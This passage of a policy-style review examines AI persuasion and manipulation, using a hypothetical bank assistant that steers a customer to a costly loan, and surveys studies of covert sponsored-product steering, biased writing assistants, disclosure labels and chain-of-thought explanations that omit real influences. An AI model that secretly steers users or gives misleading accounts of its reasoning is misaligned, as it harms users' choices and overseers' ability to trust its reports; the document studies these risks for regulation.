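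Disagreement over standards is harder to resolve. A list of forbidden techniques is easy to apply, but companies could drop those techniques and keep their influence. If appeals to fear and guilt put people off, a company would lose nothing by dropping them. Accuracy is no better as a test, because the assistant may have told Ana nothing false, though *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) points out that several European data protection authorities treat accuracy as central to regulating generative AI. A generally worded standard leaves companies too much freedom. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, suggest that organisations correct "unacceptable manipulative practices", and expect practitioners to work out in each case what this requires.

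Regulators could begin with cases in which several standards agree, before settling the whole philosophical dispute. The bank's conduct would fail Tarsney's test, and be hard to defend on any other, if the assistant raised sales of the expensive loan, customers paid more, and many of them switched once they knew how it had presented the loans. Secretly steering people to the cheaper loan would remain in dispute.

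The most serious objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Google DeepMind and Anthropic studied their own models, chose what to count as harmful and decided what to publish. Anthropic also used Claude to classify conversations with Claude, so the classifier might share the blind spots of the model it was checking. Both companies published some unflattering results, and outside researchers can reuse their methods. But outsiders need Anthropic's permission to run the same analysis on its conversations, and a company that found something worse could choose not to publish it.

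An auditor hired by the bank would have a similar problem, since it might lose next year's contract if its report was harsh. The regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditor, paying it from a levy on all banks and requiring it to publish the results. The bank would still supply the data, but the auditor could check them by asking a random sample of borrowers which loan they had taken and whether they had used the assistant. Ana could answer both questions without knowing that the assistant had steered her.

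## Evidence on whether people notice AI influence and whether disclosure protects them

An audit could protect Ana even if she never noticed that the bank's chat assistant had steered her. She would need less protection if most customers noticed steering on their own, or if a one-sentence disclosure at the top of the chat put them on their guard. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments with thousands of people, and have also measured how much AI systems change what people think and choose.

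### How far AI can move people by arguing with them

The largest experiments concern open argument about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The combined sample was 76,977, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The models moved people 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

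The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points in total. But models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

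Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and skilled people persuade. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, some of whom chatted with an AI about a neutral topic as a control. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models also moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. When asking participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

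The AI models' advantage came from speed and length. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to short replies at human speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

The 2026 experiments tested open persuasion. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, but they could see which position it favoured and could argue back. Ana's assistant, by contrast, never told her that it favoured the expensive loan. The experiments therefore show how persuasive an AI's arguments can be, but not how far an AI could influence people without their noticing.

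### Reasons to think the danger is small

Sceptics can find much of their evidence in the same experiments, including how quickly the effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 attitude experiments after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

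Participants in the experiments were also attentive. They were paid, and in the 2026 attitude experiments they spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation. Outside a study, most people have little time for a long political argument with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so how often people see a message may matter more than how convincing it is.

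Fading matters less when a company needs to influence someone only once. Even if the assistant's effect on Ana disappeared within a week, she would still have signed the loan agreement. In politics, a conversation in January may have little effect on a vote in November, but one on the eve of the election could still matter. People may also talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make users more sceptical.

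Another sceptical argument is that people who change their minds because they have learned something are still using their own judgement. The importance of facts in both studies supports this. In the 2025 study, telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. But the argument assumes that people can sort good information from bad, and in the 2026 experiments they mostly could not. Participants whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think it had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. Someone persuaded by a mixture of true and false claims might well want to reconsider after seeing which were false, but neither study gave participants that chance.

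### Writing assistants that favour one side

Experiments with writing assistants come closer to covert influence, because the assistant seems to be helping people express their own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side.

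Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), which researchers usually call small. The critical assistant moved people about as far in the other direction. Since the two assistants had opposite effects, the cause was their slant, not just writing with help.

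Most participants did not notice the slant. When the assistant supported a participant's own view, only 10 per cent said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". When it opposed their view, 30 per cent said so, and more than half still called them balanced and reasonable. This question measures noticing imprecisely, because someone might find a suggestion one-sided but sensible. The researchers also asked about participants' original views only after the writing task, when the assistant had already influenced some of the answers.

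*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. An assistant that favoured testing shifted its users' views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote without help. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions.

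The experiment also tested whether people's views had changed only because they learned new information. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views moved less, so new information cannot explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the assistant's side of the question easier to call to mind.

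The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics, including fracking and the death penalty. The researchers measured participants' views weeks in advance, which makes the result more reliable than a comparison between groups alone. Views again moved toward the assistant's side, but the control group's views did not change. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

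Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shifts may have faded. But their findings bear more directly on authenticity than those from the political conversations, because many participants held a view that the assistant had helped to form and gave an incorrect account of where it came from. Christman's test requires people to reflect with an adequate account of how a view arose, which these participants lacked.

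People notice some biased suggestions. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI coach suggested what participants might say in a conversation. Of the 80 who had directive coaching, 34 described rejecting or ignoring suggestions that seemed inappropriate, biased or out of line with their aims. People can therefore resist suggestions they dislike, but the suggestions may still have influenced their thinking, since Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a shift even among people who accepted no suggestions.

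### Advisers with hidden aims

An AI adviser can also have a hidden interest in what someone decides, as the bank's assistant did. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had participants discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Some participants had a neutral agent, and the others had one that secretly favoured a harmful option. One version of the second agent also had a set of manipulative strategies.

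Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. Afterwards, those who had talked to a manipulative agent rated the option it favoured 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 standard deviations lower, than those who had talked to the neutral agent. Part of this gap arose because the neutral agent gave good advice, which made people more likely to put the best option first. By pursuing hidden aims, the manipulative agents therefore deprived participants of the help an honest adviser would have given and also moved some toward a bad choice.

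These shifts are larger than those Jakesch and colleagues found, but the outcomes differ too much for a direct comparison. People may hold a general opinion about social media more firmly than a preference among options in a scenario they have just read. The influence is also harder to defend as useful information, because the researchers designed the option the agent promoted to be worse. Even so, a changed rating does not show whether someone would have kept the new preference after learning which option the agent was meant to promote.

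### Sponsored books

The experiment closest to Ana's case concerns shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a real catalogue. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

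The results depended on what the researchers told the AI model to do:

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | not compared here |
| Chat with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | not compared here |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

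On the search page and in the neutral chat, participants named the promoted books with an average accuracy below 4 per cent. The order of the books made little difference to what people chose, but instructing the model to persuade them had a large effect. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, but it still worked on many people and fewer of them noticed.

The model seems to have persuaded people mainly by playing down the alternatives. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had raised doubts about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. These are only correlations, because the model chose its own tactics in each conversation. Ana's assistant did much the same when it mentioned the cheaper loan only in passing.

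On these figures, hiding the persuasion would also make it harder for a customer to prove that the model changed her choice. Of every 100 people who used the persuasive model, 61.2 chose a sponsored book. Compared with the neutral chat, the model changed the choice of at least 34.4 of those 61.2, or 56 per cent, so a typical buyer could say that it had more likely than not changed hers. When the model hid its aim, the figure was at least 13.9 out of 40.7, or 34 per cent. That minimum would not be enough to prove a buyer's case, and she would also be less likely to suspect that the model had influenced her.

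The experiment shows what AI models can do for an advertiser, but it doesn't show what companies do now. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the main AI services that carried advertisements in May 2026 generally showed them as clearly labelled units. ChatGPT, for example, could show some users advertisements below its replies. Anthropic has said that Claude will carry no advertisements. But operators could easily get the models to go further. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of an alternative after a gentle instruction from the operator.

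### Telling people that an AI is involved

A notice could tell Ana that she is talking to an AI, that the AI has an aim, or how it is pursuing that aim. The first is the easiest to mandate and is what chatbot disclosure rules mostly require.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-generated message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a person had, and gave the rest no label. The 2025 preprint reports that the messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

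Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or their source less competent, when they thought an AI had written them. These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, because people can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it. In one experiment in the survey, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

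This kind of label does not reveal what the speaker wants. Gallegos and colleagues also tested single messages, so their result may not hold for long conversations in which people gradually come to trust an assistant.

### Telling people that the AI has an aim

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and told others about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less, even though the advance warning gave people a reason to be careful. The wording may partly explain this. Dolan reports a warning about the assistant's bias, while Scientific American describes one about possible misinformation. Someone looking for false statements could easily miss suggestions that were true but one-sided.

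Salvi and colleagues gave their participants more specific information. They told one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who had no warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but the warning and labels may still have had an effect. Each group had only about 400 people, enough to detect a change of about 10 percentage points. The published margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, so other differences between them could have affected the result.

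The labels appear to have left most of the effect in place. Even with labels, participants identified the books the chatbot had favoured with an average accuracy of only 35 per cent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without connecting it to the chatbot's enthusiasm for it.

A stronger warning had a clearer effect in an experiment on economic beliefs. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. ChatGPT tried to change the belief in a short conversation. Some participants first read a warning that the model had learned from sources that favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version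 of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28 per cent reduction in the model's effect (plausible range 16 to 40 per cent). A milder partisan warning reduced the effect by 23 per cent. Both warnings reduced it more than a general statement that AI models can be biased and that their developers try to correct this. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

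This suggests that a warning works better if it tells people which side the AI favours. But the researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful and to defend the view of most economists, so the warning made people more resistant to what was probably good information. The warning may also have worked partly by stirring up party loyalty. A warning that reduces an AI's influence can therefore fail to improve people's judgement. If the bank's notice made Ana distrust everything the assistant said, she might ignore its accurate figures on the total cost of each loan.

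### Telling people how the AI pursues its aim

None of these warnings described what the AI was doing as it happened. A useful notice in the bookshop might have said that the chatbot had described the sponsored book at length, given each of the others one dull sentence and raised doubts about two of them. The defensive systems Tarsney proposes could give Ana a similar notice about the two loans. Williams-Ceci also wonders whether people need such help at the moment they see a biased suggestion.

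Researchers could test this by randomly giving customers one of three notices. The first would say that they are talking to an AI, the second would add that it earns more from one product, and the third would also say what it has left out. If only the third notice changed what people chose, the problem with current labels would be their content, not disclosure in general. Detecting a fall from 38 to 34 per cent in the share choosing the expensive loan would take about 2,250 people in each group, more than five times as many as Salvi and colleagues had.

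Changing the form of the answer might work better than adding a notice. *Just Ask for a Table* finds that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in 12 AI models. This makes sense if the models steer people by neglecting the alternatives, because a table gives every option the same columns. But the test examined the models' answers, not people's choices. A customer who suspected nothing would also have little reason to ask for a table, so it would probably help her only if she asked out of habit or the bank had to provide one.

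### Whether people stand by the choice

Changed opinions and unnoticed bias do not show that anyone lost autonomy. To find that out, researchers have to ask people whether they endorse their decisions on reflection, as Prunkl concluded.

Salvi and colleagues came closest to doing this. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained that the experiment was about persuasion, and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive model, including the group that had seen the labels, but hardly changed among those who had used the search page. The group that had seen the labels therefore seems to have learned something from the full explanation that it had not learned from the labels.

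Salvi and colleagues stress that most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship, and infer that the models had produced genuine conviction. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In every group, more than 60 per cent of participants had taken the dollar instead of the book before they knew about the sponsorship. Only about a third had kept the book, so a 5-point fall in that share means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The figures also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider.

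The exchange offer was also the wrong way to test whether participants endorsed their choices. A participant who felt misled could exchange her book for a dollar but not for the book she would otherwise have chosen. She might keep a book she now resented choosing because it was worth more to her than a dollar. Offering Ana a free switch between loans would be a better test, because she could replace the assistant's choice with her own and the decision would matter to her.

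In the writing-assistant experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, participants who were told about the bias afterwards kept their shifted views. They may have thought about the matter and decided that the assistant's side was right, or they may have been unable to undo the effect because the assistant had changed which arguments came to mind when they reflected. Surveying only their current opinions would not distinguish these explanations. Researchers could learn more by giving people the strongest arguments that the assistant had left out, waiting a few weeks, and asking whether they still held the view and why.

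## Evidence on whether explanations, appeals and human oversight work

Ana knows that the bank has refused her a loan and that she can question the decision, so explanations, appeals and human review should be most likely to protect people in cases like hers. To do so, an explanation has to give the real grounds for the refusal, an appeal has to reach the people the bank has misjudged, and a reviewer has to catch more mistakes than they add. Researchers have measured how often each of these happens.

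### Explanations that predict a model's outputs

A bank with an opaque model may use separate software to explain it afterwards. Some of this software looks for simple rules that give the same results as the model. But two different rules can give nearly the same results. If most people in a district belong to one ethnic group, a bank that uses a rule about postcodes will refuse many of the same people as it would with a rule about ethnicity.

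Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations could mislead people with legal training. They asked 47 law students what a model that advises judges on bail should take into account. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to count earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

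Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Only 9.1 per cent of those who saw the actual rules trusted it, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender, and 88 per cent of those whose explanation also mentioned the two approved facts. Every explanation matched the model's outputs in more than 97 per cent of cases, so checking the explanations against the outputs would not have exposed the misleading ones.

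Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Six other students could question the explanation software, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Being able to ask questions may therefore help, but six people are too few to show that it does, and a customer has to know what to ask.

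### Whether language models name what changed their answers

Language models can write explanations of their own decisions, and many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a loan officer giving reasons. Researchers test whether the stated reasoning is accurate by changing one fact in a case, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions that fact.

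In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied bias in AI hiring decisions and whether the models' stated reasons revealed it. They gave several models real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and told the models not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. Neither a keyword search nor a second AI model found any stated reason that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also closely examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasons for 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed the decision, and found no mention of either.

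*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that included loan decisions. On 2,500 invented applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people 3.7 percentage points more often if a sentence said that they belonged to a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. If Ana had received that refusal, she would have read a clear reason about her debts and might have spent a year paying them off, even though the approved applicant had the same debts.

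These experiments do not show that models usually omit the reasons for their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for unmentioned influences, and those they found in hiring mostly changed acceptance rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the cases where they reported no unmentioned influence, this was because the model had cited the factor. Newer models have since been released and may not have the same biases.

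Other researchers plant a hint and check whether the model acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, to 53.9 per cent for a Stanford professor's supposed opinion and 35.5 per cent for an answer the model had supposedly given before.

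Customers seldom see a model's full reasoning. A keyword search found that about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in some way, but only about 28.6 per cent of final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually does not learn about the hint.

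The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on who or what judges the responses. Young's main method classified 69.7 per cent of all influenced responses as acknowledging the hint, and a second method classified 82.6 per cent that way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so counting mentions can understate its faithfulness.

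### A more favourable test

An explanation may leave something out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how far a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observers were other AI models. They saw a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted the decision for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

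gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, their error rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent, a gain of about 33 per cent. Across 18 models, the actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Models' explanations of their own decisions also helped more than explanations of the same decisions by other models, even stronger ones.

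This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information. But Mayne and colleagues classed between 5 and 15 per cent of them as highly misleading, meaning that every observer who used them predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

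A bank can reasonably compare average gains when choosing between models, but Ana receives only one letter and cannot tell whether it is misleading. An explanation that is informative in general can also omit the fact that mattered most in her case. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although that detail had the largest effect on its answers.

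### Checking an explanation by changing the case

An institution that has the model can check an explanation by running the case again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check in *Would this change your answer?*. In one example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" were causing the error, and replaced them with "a" and "b". Gemma then made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation, with several such experiments, cost about one or two dollars.

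Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None made an AI observer better at predicting how a change to the case would affect the model's behaviour, although all three had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered.

Before telling Ana that she was refused because of her car loan, the bank could use the simpler method by removing the loan from her file and running the model again. If the result was still a refusal, paying off the loan would not be enough, and the bank's letter should not suggest otherwise. This would not reveal everything that influenced the model, but it would test the advice Ana is most likely to act on. It would also meet part of Cordasco and Véliz's demand for explanations that are reliable and that someone can verify, though the bank or an auditor would have to do the checking because Ana has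 no access to the model.

Developers do little to help outsiders judge their models' explanations. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports comprehensive tests of whether its models' stated reasoning reflects their actual reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but use different methods.

### What reasons do in law

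The legal argument against these explanations does not depend on how accurate they are. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes for which the law makes judges and officials give reasons. Having to give reasons makes them decide more carefully and helps the person affected to challenge the decision. It also respects both parties as people who act for reasons, and it strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people more readily accept decisions that come with reasons.

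Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explaining AI decisions to the people affected fails to serve the first three purposes. Having to justify a ruling may make a judge reconsider it, but it has no such effect on a model. The software also often produces something a lawyer would not call an explanation. They argue that explanations do serve the fourth purpose, which worries them because an explanation that does little except win acceptance can easily be used to manipulate people. The law students who trusted a model they would otherwise have rejected illustrate this danger.

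The argument is persuasive about text that software generates after a decision, but weaker when the bank itself has to give reasons, as Vredenburgh proposes. Managers who must publish and defend a lending rule can feel pressure that a model cannot. An accurate statement that the file lists a car loan also helps Ana challenge the refusal, whether a person or software wrote it.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

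American health insurance provides some of the best figures on appeals. Insurers that run Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public health scheme for older people, often require approval before treatment. They refused about 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024, according to an analysis of federal data by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and about 81 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

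Those rates imply roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, which leaves over 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so fewer than 81 per cent of the other refusals would probably have been reversed. But even one in five would be about 725,000 refusals, nearly twice as many as were reversed on appeal. A reversal does not always mean the insurer decided badly the first time, because a doctor may have supplied a missing document on appeal.

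People appeal even less often in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which serve those who buy their own insurance. KFF found that in 2023 customers on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims, and that insurers upheld 56 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. These claims usually concern treatment that the patient has already had, so doctors may have less reason to appeal. About six in ten insured adults in a 2023 KFF survey also did not know that they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

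The federal figures do not record whether software made or recommended a refusal, so the share of refusals that were automated is unknown. The appeal figures are therefore evidence of what happens when a large institution refuses people and leaves them to object, whether or not software was involved. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The timing suggests that automation contributed to the rise but does not prove it.

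The evidence is fairly clear that appeals can correct many decisions, even when the first appeal goes back to the insurer that refused the request, as in Medicare Advantage. But they help only the minority of people who appeal. A right to contest would probably help Ana if she used it, but the bank could not treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its refusals were sound.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers. A computer took people's annual income from tax records and compared the fortnightly average with what they had reported while claiming benefits. The process did not use machine learning.

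Suppose a man earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation would give him an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. His honest reports of zero income would then look false, and the benefits he received would look like a debt.

Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such a mismatch themselves, and could ask employers for records. The scheme shifted this work to recipients. They had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier, and if they did not reply, the department could rely on the average. A person who had moved house and never received the letter could end up with a debt because they had not replied.

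Some people appealed and won, but their wins did not end the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them. The department did not take the cases to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public, and it kept using averaging against everyone else. After Madeleine Masterton began a court case in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed much of the reason for a ruling.

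Deanna Amato took the government to court with help from a legal aid organisation, and in November 2019 the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A federal judge later found that the government had by then wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

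The method could be explained in a sentence, so technical opacity was not the main problem. Vredenburgh points out that publicity did help people correct their own debts. But individual challenges could not stop the calculation, because the department could lose one case at a time and keep the rule. An appeal protects other people only if the institution has to look for everyone with the same error. If Ana proved that a supplier's file was out of date, the bank would need to check its other refusals that relied on that supplier.

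### Reviewers who ignore the system, and reviewers who follow it

An advantage of human oversight is that Ana doesn't have to start it. Buijsman argues that accurate models do not guarantee good decisions, and describes two older experiments that show how oversight can fail in opposite ways.

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave an answer, saw the output of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer. They earned more for correct answers. People without the system's help were right 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for people with it. When the system disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases, so they made little use of its accuracy.

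In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an AI system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. The first group also spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the information, seemingly because they relied on the system instead of looking for themselves.

More recent experiments suggest that reviewers also pass on a system's biases. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one by Wilson and colleagues, in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred candidates of a particular race. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, they chose candidates from every group at similar rates. The reviewers could therefore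 make fair decisions, but they did little to correct an unfair system. Professional recruiters might take more care, since the participants were in an online study and had no employer or applicant to answer to.

A reviewer's skill can decline as well. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. After they started using it, the share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. But *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects similar findings, including reports from financial professionals that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. A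 loan officer who has approved a model's scores for five years may no longer be able to tell when one is wrong.

### When review improves decisions

Oversight is difficult because a reviewer must correct more errors than he or she introduces. If a model is wrong about 7 applicants in every 100, an officer who reviews all 100 and catches half of the mistakes corrects 3.5 decisions. To reduce the total number of errors, the officer must wrongly reverse fewer than 3.5 of the 93 correct decisions, or under 4 per cent. If the model is wrong about only 2 in 100, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. As the model improves, the officer has to be more selective and gets less practice in spotting mistakes.

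Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

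This suggests giving reviewers the work they can do better than the model. An officer is unlikely to have an advantage when looking at the same file as the model, but one who can phone Ana and ask about the car loan can find out that she repaid it, which the model has no other way to learn.

Reviewers also need to know when to doubt the system. Buijsman and colleagues contrast AI with other complicated equipment. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, and pilots train for each warning light. Most AI systems give no comparable signal and may report high confidence in a wildly wrong answer. Reviewers have only an overall accuracy figure, so they cannot tell which cases to examine. Buijsman and colleagues recommend warnings about likely failures, a deliberate division of work between people and AI, training that preserves skills, and enough friction to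 make people stop and think.

Some arrangements for human oversight succeed. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two kinds of breast-cancer screening. In one, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, with no more false alarms and far fewer readings.

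The radiologists were experts who read every scan themselves, and the system assigned a second reader to the riskiest cases. Later diagnoses also showed who had been right. A bank learns whether the people it accepted repay, but never whether Ana would have, so its officers get little feedback on wrongful refusals, the mistakes she most needs them to catch. The trial had no AI-only group, so it shows that the arrangement as a whole worked well, but not how much the radiologists' oversight contributed.

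### Green's argument that oversight can excuse bad systems

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with the evidence on what reviewers achieve, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and can blame that person if something goes wrong.

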